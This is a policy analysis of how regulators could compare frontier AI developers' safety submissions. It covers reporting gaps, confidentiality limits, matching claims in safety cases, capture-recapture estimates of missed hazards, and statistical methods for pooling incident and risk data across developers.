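Assumptions about other developers are mostly absent as well. The Code suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information, but it does not require a developer to state what it assumes about a competitor's safeguards. The Code also uses a marginal-risk argument itself, exempting developers from its security commitments for any model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A Model Report does not have to name that other model, so a regulator might have to ask each developer which model it used for comparison.

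Failed tests may also go unreported. A developer must report all results relevant to understanding the risk, but it decides what is relevant. It might leave out a test that it abandoned because the environment broke down, or an early version of a test that it replaced after the model did unexpectedly well. An incident report has to include near misses only if they are part of a pattern connected with a serious incident, so a developer could follow the Code without mentioning an isolated near miss.

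Employees can fill some of these gaps. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. In California, the Attorney General will publish a yearly anonymised summary of employee reports, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. An employee may well know about a test the company left out, but a regulator cannot count on someone coming forward at every developer.

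Adding the missing fields would take developers fairly little effort, since they already know whom they paid and which software they ran. In the EU, the AI Office can ask for this information without any change to the Code, because signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and provide them on request. But the regulator must first think of the right question, whereas with a standard field, developers would supply the information before anyone suspected a problem.

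### Limits on sharing

The Code does not stop AI Office staff from reading two developers' Model Reports side by side, and the reports arrive unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The main legal restriction is on how the AI Office gathers more information. A formal request must state its purpose, and the AI Act allows such requests so that a developer can demonstrate its own compliance. To ask about the industry, the AI Office would therefore have to frame its question around each recipient's own duties, as it did in August.

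Sharing the documents with anyone else is harder. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and limits access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or other agencies after weighing trade secrets and security, but a university researcher could not obtain the files and compare them independently.

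In the EU, one developer's documents could end up in a case against another. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a developer facing a fine may ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission normally shows unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents to their client or use them for anything except the case. It can withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than good. Even with these strong protections, anyone who volunteers documents for such a case accepts that the other side's advisers may see them, which gives developers some reason to withhold embarrassing test results.

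The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider whether they have recently worked for the model's developer or any other AI developer. This is a reasonable precaution against bias, though it makes experts harder to find, because many of the people who know most about testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

No single agency receives a developer's EU Model Report, its California summary and its Illinois audit. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Once the Illinois law is in force, Illinois could learn of a serious cyber breach within three days, the AI Office within five and California within fifteen. If each agency receives a report from a different developer, the agencies may not realise that the incidents have the same cause.

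Developers cannot easily solve this by exchanging files themselves. Competition law in the EU and the United States limits what commercially sensitive information competitors can share, and Model Reports contain a lot of it. A signatory must describe the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ from its current ones. It must also estimate, in its safety framework, when its models will reach the next risk tier. A competitor could use these details to time its own release. The Code encourages developers to cooperate on safety, but only in ways that comply with EU law.

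Finally, a store of every developer's submissions would be valuable to a thief. Model Reports describe safeguards and their limitations, and list the measures that protect a model's weights, so whoever stole the whole collection could choose the weakest target. The results of pooled review might be even more dangerous, because an attacker could use one method against every developer that shares a weakness. Journalists raised a similar concern when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model in May 2026. They asked how it would keep such access out of the wrong hands, and its spokesman gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

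### Why removing names hides little

California's yearly report will leave out developers' names. This protects a developer much less than it would protect one hospital patient among thousands, because there are so few AI developers.

Suppose five developers report to a state, and the state announces that the industry had six incidents. Developer A has already told the public about two, and B and C about one each. D had none, so it subtracts the four known incidents from six and learns that E had two it never announced. A journalist who doesn't know D's count could still narrow the remaining two incidents to D and E.

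Detail makes it easier to identify a company. If the report adds that one incident involved a model whose weights anyone can download, and only one of the five companies releases weights, every reader can name the company. But the report would need this kind of detail to be useful, because a developer can't work out what to check from the number six alone. Illinois will face the same choice with its combined report, which must not reveal anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A cautious official could use that rule to withhold almost all the useful detail.

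### Remedies and their costs

A regulator could publish a weakness without naming the companies involved or saying how many there were. After the Irregular incidents, for instance, it could have told every developer to check whether its test networks could reach the internet. Developers would know what to fix, and outsiders would have little information for identifying the companies by elimination. But the public would not learn which companies had been careless, and nobody outside the regulator could check its conclusion. Combining several years of incidents in one report would also make companies harder to identify, but the warning might come too late to help.

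Better redaction would preserve more evidence. In EU proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and briefly describe each passage it removes. If regulators applied the same rule to pooled review, outside readers could at least see, for example, that three developers had removed the name of a testing supplier. This would take staff time on both sides, and readers would have to trust the companies' descriptions. METR has negotiated redaction terms directly with developers, which avoids a legal process but depends on their consent.

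Approved outsiders could also read the full files under strict conditions. One model is the EU's rules for a company's outside advisers, which allow the Commission to show documents electronically or only on its own premises. Reading on the premises lowers the risk of theft but makes searching thousands of pages slow. In the United States, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper. The developers would hire these organisations, so an auditor might hesitate to upset a client. The government would also need to require auditors to report weaknesses they had seen at several companies.

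Governments could fix scattered reporting by letting one filing count in several places. Illinois must publish a list of federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, so that a developer can meet a state requirement by complying with the matching rule on the list. If developers reported incidents to one federal agency, that agency could see patterns that three states would miss. The states would then depend on the agency to look for those patterns and share what it found.

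The simplest protection against theft would be to store less information centrally. The regulator could keep an index of suppliers, tools, software versions and stated assumptions, and leave the detailed test records with the developers until it needed them. Someone who stole the index would learn which suppliers to attack, but not how to defeat each company's safeguards. If a test harness turned out to be faulty, the regulator could use the index to identify, within an afternoon, every developer that had used it. It would be much less likely to notice a shared mistake involving something nobody had thought to index.

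## Comparing the arguments across submissions

To find reasoning mistakes that several developers share, reviewers have to compare the arguments themselves, not just an index of suppliers and tools. They would rewrite every submission in one notation, work out which claims mean the same thing, and list which developers make each assumption. For AI safety cases, this procedure is still a proposal. It combines techniques engineers use on individual safety cases with a counting method that software inspectors borrowed from ecology.

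### One notation for every submission

Engineers have two common ways of breaking a safety argument into labelled pieces. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument is the rule that connects the two (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Goal Structuring Notation draws much the same pieces as a diagram. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most used graphical notation. Claims become "goals" in rectangles, arguments become "strategies" in parallelograms, and evidence becomes "solutions" in circles. Assumptions have their own symbol, and a hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has finished supporting.

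A small invented cyber argument might contain these pieces:

- **Goal:** The model gives attackers no serious help with cyberattacks.
- **Strategy:** Consider each known type of attack separately.
- **Sub-goal:** The model cannot break into a well-defended network.
- **Solution:** The model failed all 40 test tasks of this type.
- **Assumption:** The test software gave the model enough time and tools to succeed if it was able to.

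In ordinary prose, the assumption might be in an appendix or missing. Finding such pieces in a long document is slow. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. They warn that this searching can lead reviewers to judge a safety case's presentation instead of its argument.

Reviewers will also be tempted to silently fill in steps that the developer left out, which would make the safety case look better than it is. Feakins and colleagues found a missing step in a cyber template published by researchers at AISI. The template attached evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. It would be safer to mark such a gap with the hollow diamond and ask the developer to fill it. The developer should also check the finished diagram, since the regulator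 might otherwise criticize an argument the developer never made.

### Deciding which claims match

Two developers can use the same words for different claims. Lee and colleagues give the example of a "robustness claim", which two teams may understand quite differently. They say that without standard terms, safety claims are impossible to compare across organisations.

A reviewer can compare two claims by asking whether the same evidence would refute both. Suppose one developer claims that its model cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and another claims that its model cannot help a biology graduate do so. Evidence that such models help graduates but not novices would refute only the second claim. The reviewer should therefore keep the claims separate and record that the second is stronger.

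Lee and colleagues classify claims by whether they assert a property, set a constraint or describe a capability, and they classify arguments and evidence in a similar way. This could speed up the search for matches, but the categories overlap by design, so two claims with the same label may still differ. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry where oversight bodies could store verified safety cases and compare them. They tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from comparing several developers' frontier models.

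### An invented example with four developers

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each claim that their model adds no serious risk of cyberattack and no serious risk of biological attack. Evaluator X ran the cyber tests for A, B and C. C and D each make a marginal-risk argument about biology that cites the other's released model. In the table, "needed" means the claim fails if the assumption is false, and "has backup" means the developer gave a second, separate argument for the claim.

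| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Claims that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's cyber tests bring out the most a model can do | Cyber: needed | Cyber: has backup | Cyber: needed | – | 3 |
| D's own cyber tests bring out the most its model can do | – | – | – | Cyber: needed | 1 |
| Account monitoring would stop a cyberattacker | – | Cyber: has backup | – | – | 1 |
| Biological attackers have no laboratory training | Biology: needed | Biology: needed | – | – | 2 |
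| D's model already offers the same biological help | – | – | Biology: needed | – | 1 |
| C's model already offers the same biological help | – | – | – | Biology: needed | 1 |

The regulator should first inspect the assumption about X, because it supports three of the eight top-level claims. It should then inspect the assumption that biological attackers lack laboratory training, which two developers may have adopted without knowing that the other had. The regulator could commission one study of this assumption instead of asking A and B to defend it separately.

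Suppose an inspector finds that X's software cut off every attempt after an hour, which was too short for the harder tasks. Reviewers start at the false assumption, move up each diagram, and mark every claim that is unsupported without it. A's and C's cyber claims are now unsupported. B's still has support for now because B also argued that its account monitoring would stop an attacker, but the claim depends entirely on that monitoring, so a reviewer should examine the monitoring much more closely. D's cyber claim is unaffected. The finding shows that neither A nor C has a sound argument that its model is safe, but it doesn't prove that either model is dangerous.

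The reviewers then check whether anything they have marked matters to another submission. Suppose C withdraws its model while X repeats the tests. D had argued that its own model adds little biological risk because attackers can already use C's, so D's biological claim fails as well, even though D never hired X and the original fault had nothing to do with biology. If D then withdraws its model, C can no longer cite D's model when it tries to return to the market. The two assumptions behind this chain each support only one claim, so a reviewer who ranked assumptions only by the number of claims they support would have put them near the bottom.

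Engineers already trace faults upwards in this way within a single system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers start with a component that might fail and work out how its failure would affect the system. They use the results to design the system so that no single failure can create a hazard. A regulator could pursue a similar goal for the industry, for instance by asking some of X's clients to have their most important tests repeated elsewhere.

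The table is seriously limited because it contains only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. A blank cell may mean that the developer does not rely on the assumption, or that it relies on it without saying so. Reviewers should record these two cases differently and ask the developer when they cannot tell which applies. The table would also miss similar mistakes by models that share no supplier, because no developer would think to list "our model and safeguards fail differently from everyone else's" as an assumption. McDermid and colleagues ask whether engineers' ideas about such shared failures could help to assess AI safeguards, but they offer this only as a direction for research.

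### Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

In safety-critical industries, engineers usually list the hazards first and then build the safety argument around them, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). If AI developers do this too, the overlap between two developers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed.

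The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. An ecologist catches 20 deer, marks them and lets them go. Later she catches 15 deer and finds marks on 10, or two-thirds of them. The 20 marked deer are therefore probably about two-thirds of the herd, so the herd numbers about 30. In general, the estimate is the size of the first catch multiplied by the size of the second, divided by the number of animals caught both times.

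Software inspectors adapted this method to estimate the number of defects, comparing two inspectors' findings instead of two catches of deer. For safety cases, suppose one developer lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The developers have listed 25 distinct hazards between them, so about five are missing, though the calculation doesn't show which ones.

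The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two developers find hazards independently. A shared template breaks the second assumption. Suppose that eight of the ten common hazards appear on both lists only because both developers copied them from the same template. Apart from those eight, one developer found 12 hazards and the other found seven, with two in common. The estimate for hazards outside the template is 12 × 7 / 2 = 42. Adding the eight from the template gives a total of 50, so about 25 hazards are missing, not five. Counting the copied hazards as independent findings made the developers look more thorough than they were.

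The corrected figure is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the developers had found three hazards in common outside the template instead of two, the same calculation would give about 12 missing hazards. The estimate also depends heavily on which hazards a reviewer judges to be the same. In the original example, a reviewer who missed two of the ten matches, perhaps because the developers used different names, would estimate about ten missing hazards instead of five.

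*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method with software professionals at NASA, who inspected requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more, the paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also concluded that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions and that inspectors therefore underestimate the remaining faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) still called for experience of using the method in practice.

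The estimate is harder to make for AI because each developer describes its own model, whereas those inspectors all read the same document. If one model can control a computer and another cannot, some hazards will rightly appear on only one list. The smaller overlap raises the estimate, which may hide the effect of a shared template. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing only hazards that apply to both models.

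A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for hazards, but the estimate has too many sources of error to justify stopping when it is low. The 15 hazards that appear on just one list are more immediately useful, because the regulator can raise each one with the developer that omitted it.

### Templates and what they leave out

Standard templates would save reviewers much of the rewriting and matching. If every developer stated its assumptions about attackers under the same heading, a reviewer could fill in a row of the table in minutes. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning parts of safety cases into hard standards where appropriate, partly because standards are more objective than soft guidelines.

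Feakins and colleagues object that fixed rules defeat the purpose of safety cases, which is to let a company argue from its own circumstances. Their objection is stronger when submissions are pooled. If all four developers in the example had copied the AISI cyber template, each submission would be missing the same step, and reviewers might be reassured to find four matching arguments. A developer filling in the template would also have less reason to think about hazards that the template has no heading for.

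A sensible compromise is to use standard fields for facts and assumptions but let developers write their own arguments. Developers could also submit a hazard list before seeing any standard one. This would preserve some of the independence that capture-recapture needs, though not all, since safety staff at different companies read the same research and sometimes move between employers.

### Putting doubts on the record

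Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose safety case requires that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A defeater can be a reason to think the claim is false or a flaw in the reasoning behind it, such as relying on wind measurements taken only at ground level.

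Recorded defeaters would be especially useful in pooled review because one developer's doubt can apply to another's claim. Suppose B had asked whether X's software allowed enough time, and had added its monitoring argument for that reason. If B's submission had recorded the doubt, a regulator could have asked A and C the same question before any inspector found the fault.

Gohar and colleagues report that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often ad hoc. They drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record should contain, including who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, how the developer answered it, and what risk remains. They have published a collection of these records for others to reuse and tried the format on two systems, but they have not yet tested whether the format helps reviewers find more problems.

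Developers also have an incentive to leave out doubts. A submission with ten open defeaters looks weaker than one that mentions no doubts, even if its developer just searched harder for problems. If a regulator counted defeaters against the developer, companies would soon list fewer.

Confident writing can mislead reviewers, particularly when they cannot examine the evidence behind it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 organisations reporting on their AI risk management, few of which disclosed their full methods. Rewriting each submission in a common notation, with claims as rectangles and tests as circles, removes some of the polish and shows which claims have no evidence under them. Weak and strong tests both appear as circles, though, so someone still has to read the test reports.

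### How far reviewers agree

Even experts with a marking scheme can disagree about the quality of an objection. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated objections, or defeaters, to the safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts gave each defeater zero, one or two points for how well it identified a flaw, where the flaw occurred and why it mattered.

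Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and one when they always agree. The results ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The two experts with the lowest kappa gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, but both gave mostly top marks, so chance alone would have produced about as many matches. Their low kappa therefore partly reflects how little their scores varied, but it still provides no evidence that they could pick out the same weak defeaters.

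The figures don't apply directly to matching claims across developers, because these experts were judging objections. Matching claims is arguably harder, since the reviewer must understand several systems and has no fixed marking scheme. A regulator could have two people build the assumption table separately, then examine every cell where their tables differ. This would double the work of an already slow task, but the regulator would also learn from the disputed cells which submissions were unclear.

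### What machines can contribute

Language models could speed up the reading, but the published tests are discouraging and use models that are now old. Yu and colleagues used four models from 2024 and early 2025 to review four assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. All four models gave middling ratings on average, but their individual ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict, with a kappa between −0.16 and 0.15. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that the assurance case for a medical pump had no support for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. But the models sometimes referred to parts of a safety case that did not exist, and they failed to list all the duplicate labels when prompted to.

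Other researchers have used models to generate defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024) found in *CoDefeater*, which gives early results on two systems, that models could produce both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), surveyed 14 publications in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy". In one study, a model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters for a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in studies of this type were public before the models finished training, so the models may have been repeating their training data.

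Newer models would probably score higher, but they may have read even more of the published examples. A fairer test would use unpublished submissions with planted faults, such as a false assumption shared by two fictional developers. A regulator could then compare how many faults a model found with how many human reviewers found working alone.

Rohlinger and colleagues instead trained a program to rate defeaters as the experts had. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no mistakes. They trained it on defeaters that the two experts had rated alike, so the score is weak evidence that it could settle cases where experts disagree.

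The most promising use of a model in pooled review is probably to search thousands of pages for passages that might state the same assumption, with a reviewer checking each suggestion against the original text. Graydon and Lehman caution that supervising a machine is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A reviewer could reject a false match in a few minutes but wouldn't know about a missed one, so some reviewers would still have to read a sample of the submissions in full without the model's suggestions.

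## Combining the numbers across submissions

Reviewers who have matched the claims in several submissions may also want to combine the numbers behind them. They might ask how likely it is that any developer's model will cause serious harm this year, or whether one developer has more incidents than the rest. Statisticians have standard methods for both questions, and the arithmetic is fairly easy, but the answers depend on assumptions about the developers that a regulator often can't check.

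So far, developers have published few numbers that anyone could combine. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers state their risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a given percentage chance of a given dollar loss each year. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), no developer did so. The worked examples therefore use imaginary developers and figures.

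### Adding the risks

Suppose five developers each estimate that their model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident this year. Let *p* be this chance and *n* the number of developers. If the incidents are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five developers avoid an incident is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. The chance of at least one incident is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

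Adding the five risks gives 5%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts years in which two developers have incidents. The error is tiny for small risks but grows quickly as the risks increase. Five risks of 20% add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one incident is 67%.

Incidents also differ in severity, so a regulator may prefer to add up expected harm, the average harm per year over many imagined years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for each type of attack as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without AI. A regulator can add expected harms even when the incidents are linked.

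But the developers must all subtract the same baseline. Suppose attackers could do an extra $10 million of harm a year with either A's model or B's, but no more with both. If A and B each compare their model with a world without AI, each reports $10 million, and the regulator's total of $20 million is twice the true figure. If each compares its model with a world in which the other's is available, both report zero, and the regulator's total is zero. To get the right total, the regulator would have to treat the two models as one source of harm.

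Developers' thresholds use different baselines. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, whose baseline is attackers without generative AI.

### When one cause can affect everyone

The five developers may share a supplier or a mistaken assumption, so their incidents may not be independent. The simplest model engineers use to account for this is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of each developer's risk that comes from one cause shared by all of them. The shared cause then has probability β*p*, and each developer has a separate risk of (1 − β)*p*. The model assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every member of the group fails (*Beta Factor Model*, from the software company PTC).

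If a tenth of each developer's 1% risk comes from the shared cause, β is 0.1. The shared cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and each developer has a separate 0.9% risk:

- Chance of at least one incident: 1 − (1 − β*p*) × (1 − (1 − β)*p*)⁵ = 1 − 0.999 × 0.991⁵ = 4.5%
- Chance that all five have an incident: almost exactly β*p* = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

If incidents at the five developers were independent, the chance that all five have one would be *p*⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. A small shared cause makes that outcome about ten million times more likely.

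| Share of risk from the common cause (β) | At least one incident | All five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 1 in 200 |

The chance of at least one incident *falls* as β rises, because the same number of incidents is bunched into fewer years. A regulator that tracked only this figure would think the industry was getting safer as its developers became more alike. Dependence matters most for simultaneous failures, which may also be the hardest to handle, since customers would have no unaffected model to switch to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists simultaneous failures across multiple models among the possible sources of severe risk.

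*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026), by two staff members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports the same pattern at a site with two nearly identical reactors. It uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents occur by combining the frequencies of their parts. It puts core damage at about 1.25 times per 10,000 years of operation for one reactor, and at about 1.3 times per 100,000 years for both together. If the reactors failed independently, the chance of damage to both in one year would be only about 1.6 in 100 million, roughly 800 times lower. Yet the chance of damage to at least one reactor is only about 5% below the sum of the two reactors' individual chances. Earthquakes account for 53% of the risk to both reactors, and loss of a shared type of cooling-water system for another 25%.

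Choosing β is the hard part. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that most models of common-cause failure rely on operating data. AI has very little of it. Even with decades of reactor records, Cooper and Kuritzky had to use cautious generic values for the links between the two reactors, because real examples were scarce.

A regulator also couldn't safely borrow a value of β from another industry. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) lists 131 common-cause events and 1,346 independent failures for emergency diesel generators, so about 9% of the events had a shared cause. For heat exchangers, the figure was 38%. The counts include partial failures and these percentages aren't exactly β, but they suggest how much β can vary between two kinds of equipment in the same plants.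 An AI regulator would do better to try a wide range of values and see whether its decision changes.

The beta-factor model is also too simple for a cause that affects only some developers, as Irregular's test environments did. The alpha-factor model instead uses a separate fraction for each number of developers affected. If 90 of 100 past incidents had affected one developer, seven had affected two and three had affected four, the fractions would be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. This model is more realistic, but the regulator would need enough incidents to estimate each fraction, including those for the rarest incidents, which it would care about most.

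### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs its model 1,000 times and sees no incidents. The true rate may still be above zero, since the developer may have been lucky. Let *r* be the true rate per run and *m* the number of runs. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*)ᵐ. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, a statistician looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

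(1 − *r*)ᵐ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3 / *m*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is about 3 incidents per 1,000 runs.

If five developers each have 1,000 clean runs, a regulator can pool them into 5,000 and get an upper limit of 0.6 per 1,000. That is an improvement only if the developers share one rate. If four of them have no risk at all, the fifth could have a rate of 3 per 1,000 and the average would still be 0.6. The regulator therefore learns nothing from pooling about the worst developer beyond what that developer's own record showed.

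A developer also needs a very long record without incidents to show that its incident rate is very low. Anthropic's first search found incidents in about one in 23,500 test runs. A developer would need roughly 70,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was lower. It would need 30 million years without a catastrophe to show the same for the limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched, a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year.

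The rule also assumes that each run is an independent trial. Irregular traced one fault to a scenario that used the name of a real web domain, and repeating a different scenario would never have exposed it. If a faulty scenario fails every time, a developer that runs ten scenarios 100 times each has made ten independent observations, not 1,000. Even if all ten scenarios are clean, about a quarter of all such scenarios could still be faulty.

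### Estimating each developer's rate

Suppose that the five developers have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 incidents, again in 1,000 runs each. The plain average is 2 per 1,000, but this describes none of them well. If all five had a true rate of 2 per 1,000, each would have only about a 1-in-900 chance of eight or more incidents. A regulator that published just the average would make the fifth developer look safer than its results suggest and the other four look less safe.

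If the regulator instead judged each developer on its own record alone, it would estimate a rate of zero for the first two, which is hard to believe after only 1,000 runs. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each developer's rate from both its own data and the industry's, giving more weight to the developer's own data when there is more of it.

The method starts with a prior, a description of how rates vary across the industry before anyone looks at a particular developer's record. For rates, statisticians often use a gamma distribution, which has a shape *a* and a weight *b*, measured here in runs. Its average is *a* / *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 250 runs, the average is 2 per 1,000, the same as the plain average, and the prior counts for as much as 250 runs of real evidence. The low shape value means that most developers are expected to be below average and a few far above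 it. If a developer has *x* incidents in *m* runs, its estimated rate is:

(*a* + *x*) / (*b* + *m*)

For the fifth developer, this is (0.5 + 8) / (250 + 1,000), or 6.8 per 1,000.

| Developer | Incidents in 1,000 runs | Plain average, per 1,000 | Partially pooled estimate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |

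Each estimate is 80% the developer's own rate and 20% the industry average, because 1,000 of the 1,250 runs in the formula are the developer's own. The industry average has more influence when a developer has less data. For a small developer with one incident in 100 runs, its own rate is 10 per 1,000, but the partially pooled estimate is 4.3 per 1,000. The lower figure seems right, since a single incident in 100 runs could easily be bad luck.

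But the regulator has to justify the weight. If it kept the same average but counted the prior as 2,500 runs, E's estimate would fall to 3.7 and A's would rise to 1.4, so E would look much less unusual. Statisticians usually estimate the weight from how widely the records differ, but five developers provide very little information for that estimate. The regulator could publish its results for several weights, and should be suspicious of any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

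The NRC found that some nuclear plants had the same kinds of failure repeatedly, and warned that their true failure rates might be higher than the industry average. An AI regulator could use the statistics to find an outlier like developer E. It would then have to ask the developer whether its model was more dangerous, its tests were harder, or its staff were better at noticing incidents, because the statistics can't distinguish between these explanations.

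### When the calculations mislead

Developers may define incidents differently. Suppose E counts every unauthorised connection, while the other four count only those that reach a real company's systems. Under the stricter definition, E might have one incident instead of eight, and the regulator would have singled out the developer with the most thorough reporting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduces this problem by having engineers recode plants' failure reports to one standard and a second engineer check each record (St. Germain, 2014, *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*). When fire reports came from inconsistent sources, the NRC limited its study to rough patterns and trends. AI regulators should be willing to limit their analysis in the same way when developers' reports are inconsistent.

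Selective reporting is harder to correct, because the regulator doesn't know what is missing. If developers notice and report only half of their incidents, 1,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit of about 6 incidents per 1,000 runs, not 3. Collecting more reports would make the estimate look more precise without removing the error. Numerical risk thresholds could make the problem worse. Experts surveyed for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

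A long record may also cover several models. Suppose a developer has 900 runs without an incident on an old model, then two incidents in 100 runs on a new one. The combined rate is 2 per 1,000, but the new model's rate is 20 per 1,000. Throwing away the old data leaves only 100 runs, too few for a reliable estimate. The regulator could reasonably give the old runs less weight, but it would have to judge how similar the two models were.

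Results can vary a lot even for a single named model. Anterola and colleagues report that AISI first recorded three successes in ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and later recorded six in ten. With so few attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. Because these ranges overlap, it is unclear from the numbers alone whether the model's true success rate changed. A regulator that pooled such results without their ranges could easily mistake chance for a trend.

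For the worst risks, there may be no usable frequency. Nobody can count the pandemics caused with the help of AI models and divide by the number of models. Anterola and colleagues tried to build a numerical threshold for biological attacks by multiplying the chance of success at each step, but concluded that there was too little evidence. For cyberattacks, they estimated that making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available might add about $68 billion of harm a year. They acknowledge that this figure rests on values they assumed and ignores the benefits of AI to defenders. The estimate of worldwide cybercrime they started from ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A regulator could learn from seeing which assumptions matter most in such an estimate, but a total built from five of them would look far more precise than it was.

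### One limit for the whole industry

A government could set a risk limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. Suppose it limits the industry's chance of causing a defined catastrophe to 1% per year. Five developers could then each have a share of 0.2%. If a sixth developer enters, either every share falls to about 0.17% or the total rises.

The best argument for a shared limit is that a limit on each developer does not control the total. Nuclear limits usually apply to one reactor at a time. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that operators in the United States must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors at that limit would produce about one case of core damage per century, and building more reactors would raise the figure without breaking any rule. Anthropic recognises that the total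 matters in AI too. Anterola and colleagues quote its description of safety as "a collective action problem" in which catastrophic risk depends on many developers.

A shared limit would also move the decision about how much risk is acceptable from companies to the public. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. But signatories to the EU's Code of Practice set their own thresholds for acceptable systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. Five companies could therefore each make a defensible choice without anyone deciding whether the combined risk is acceptable.

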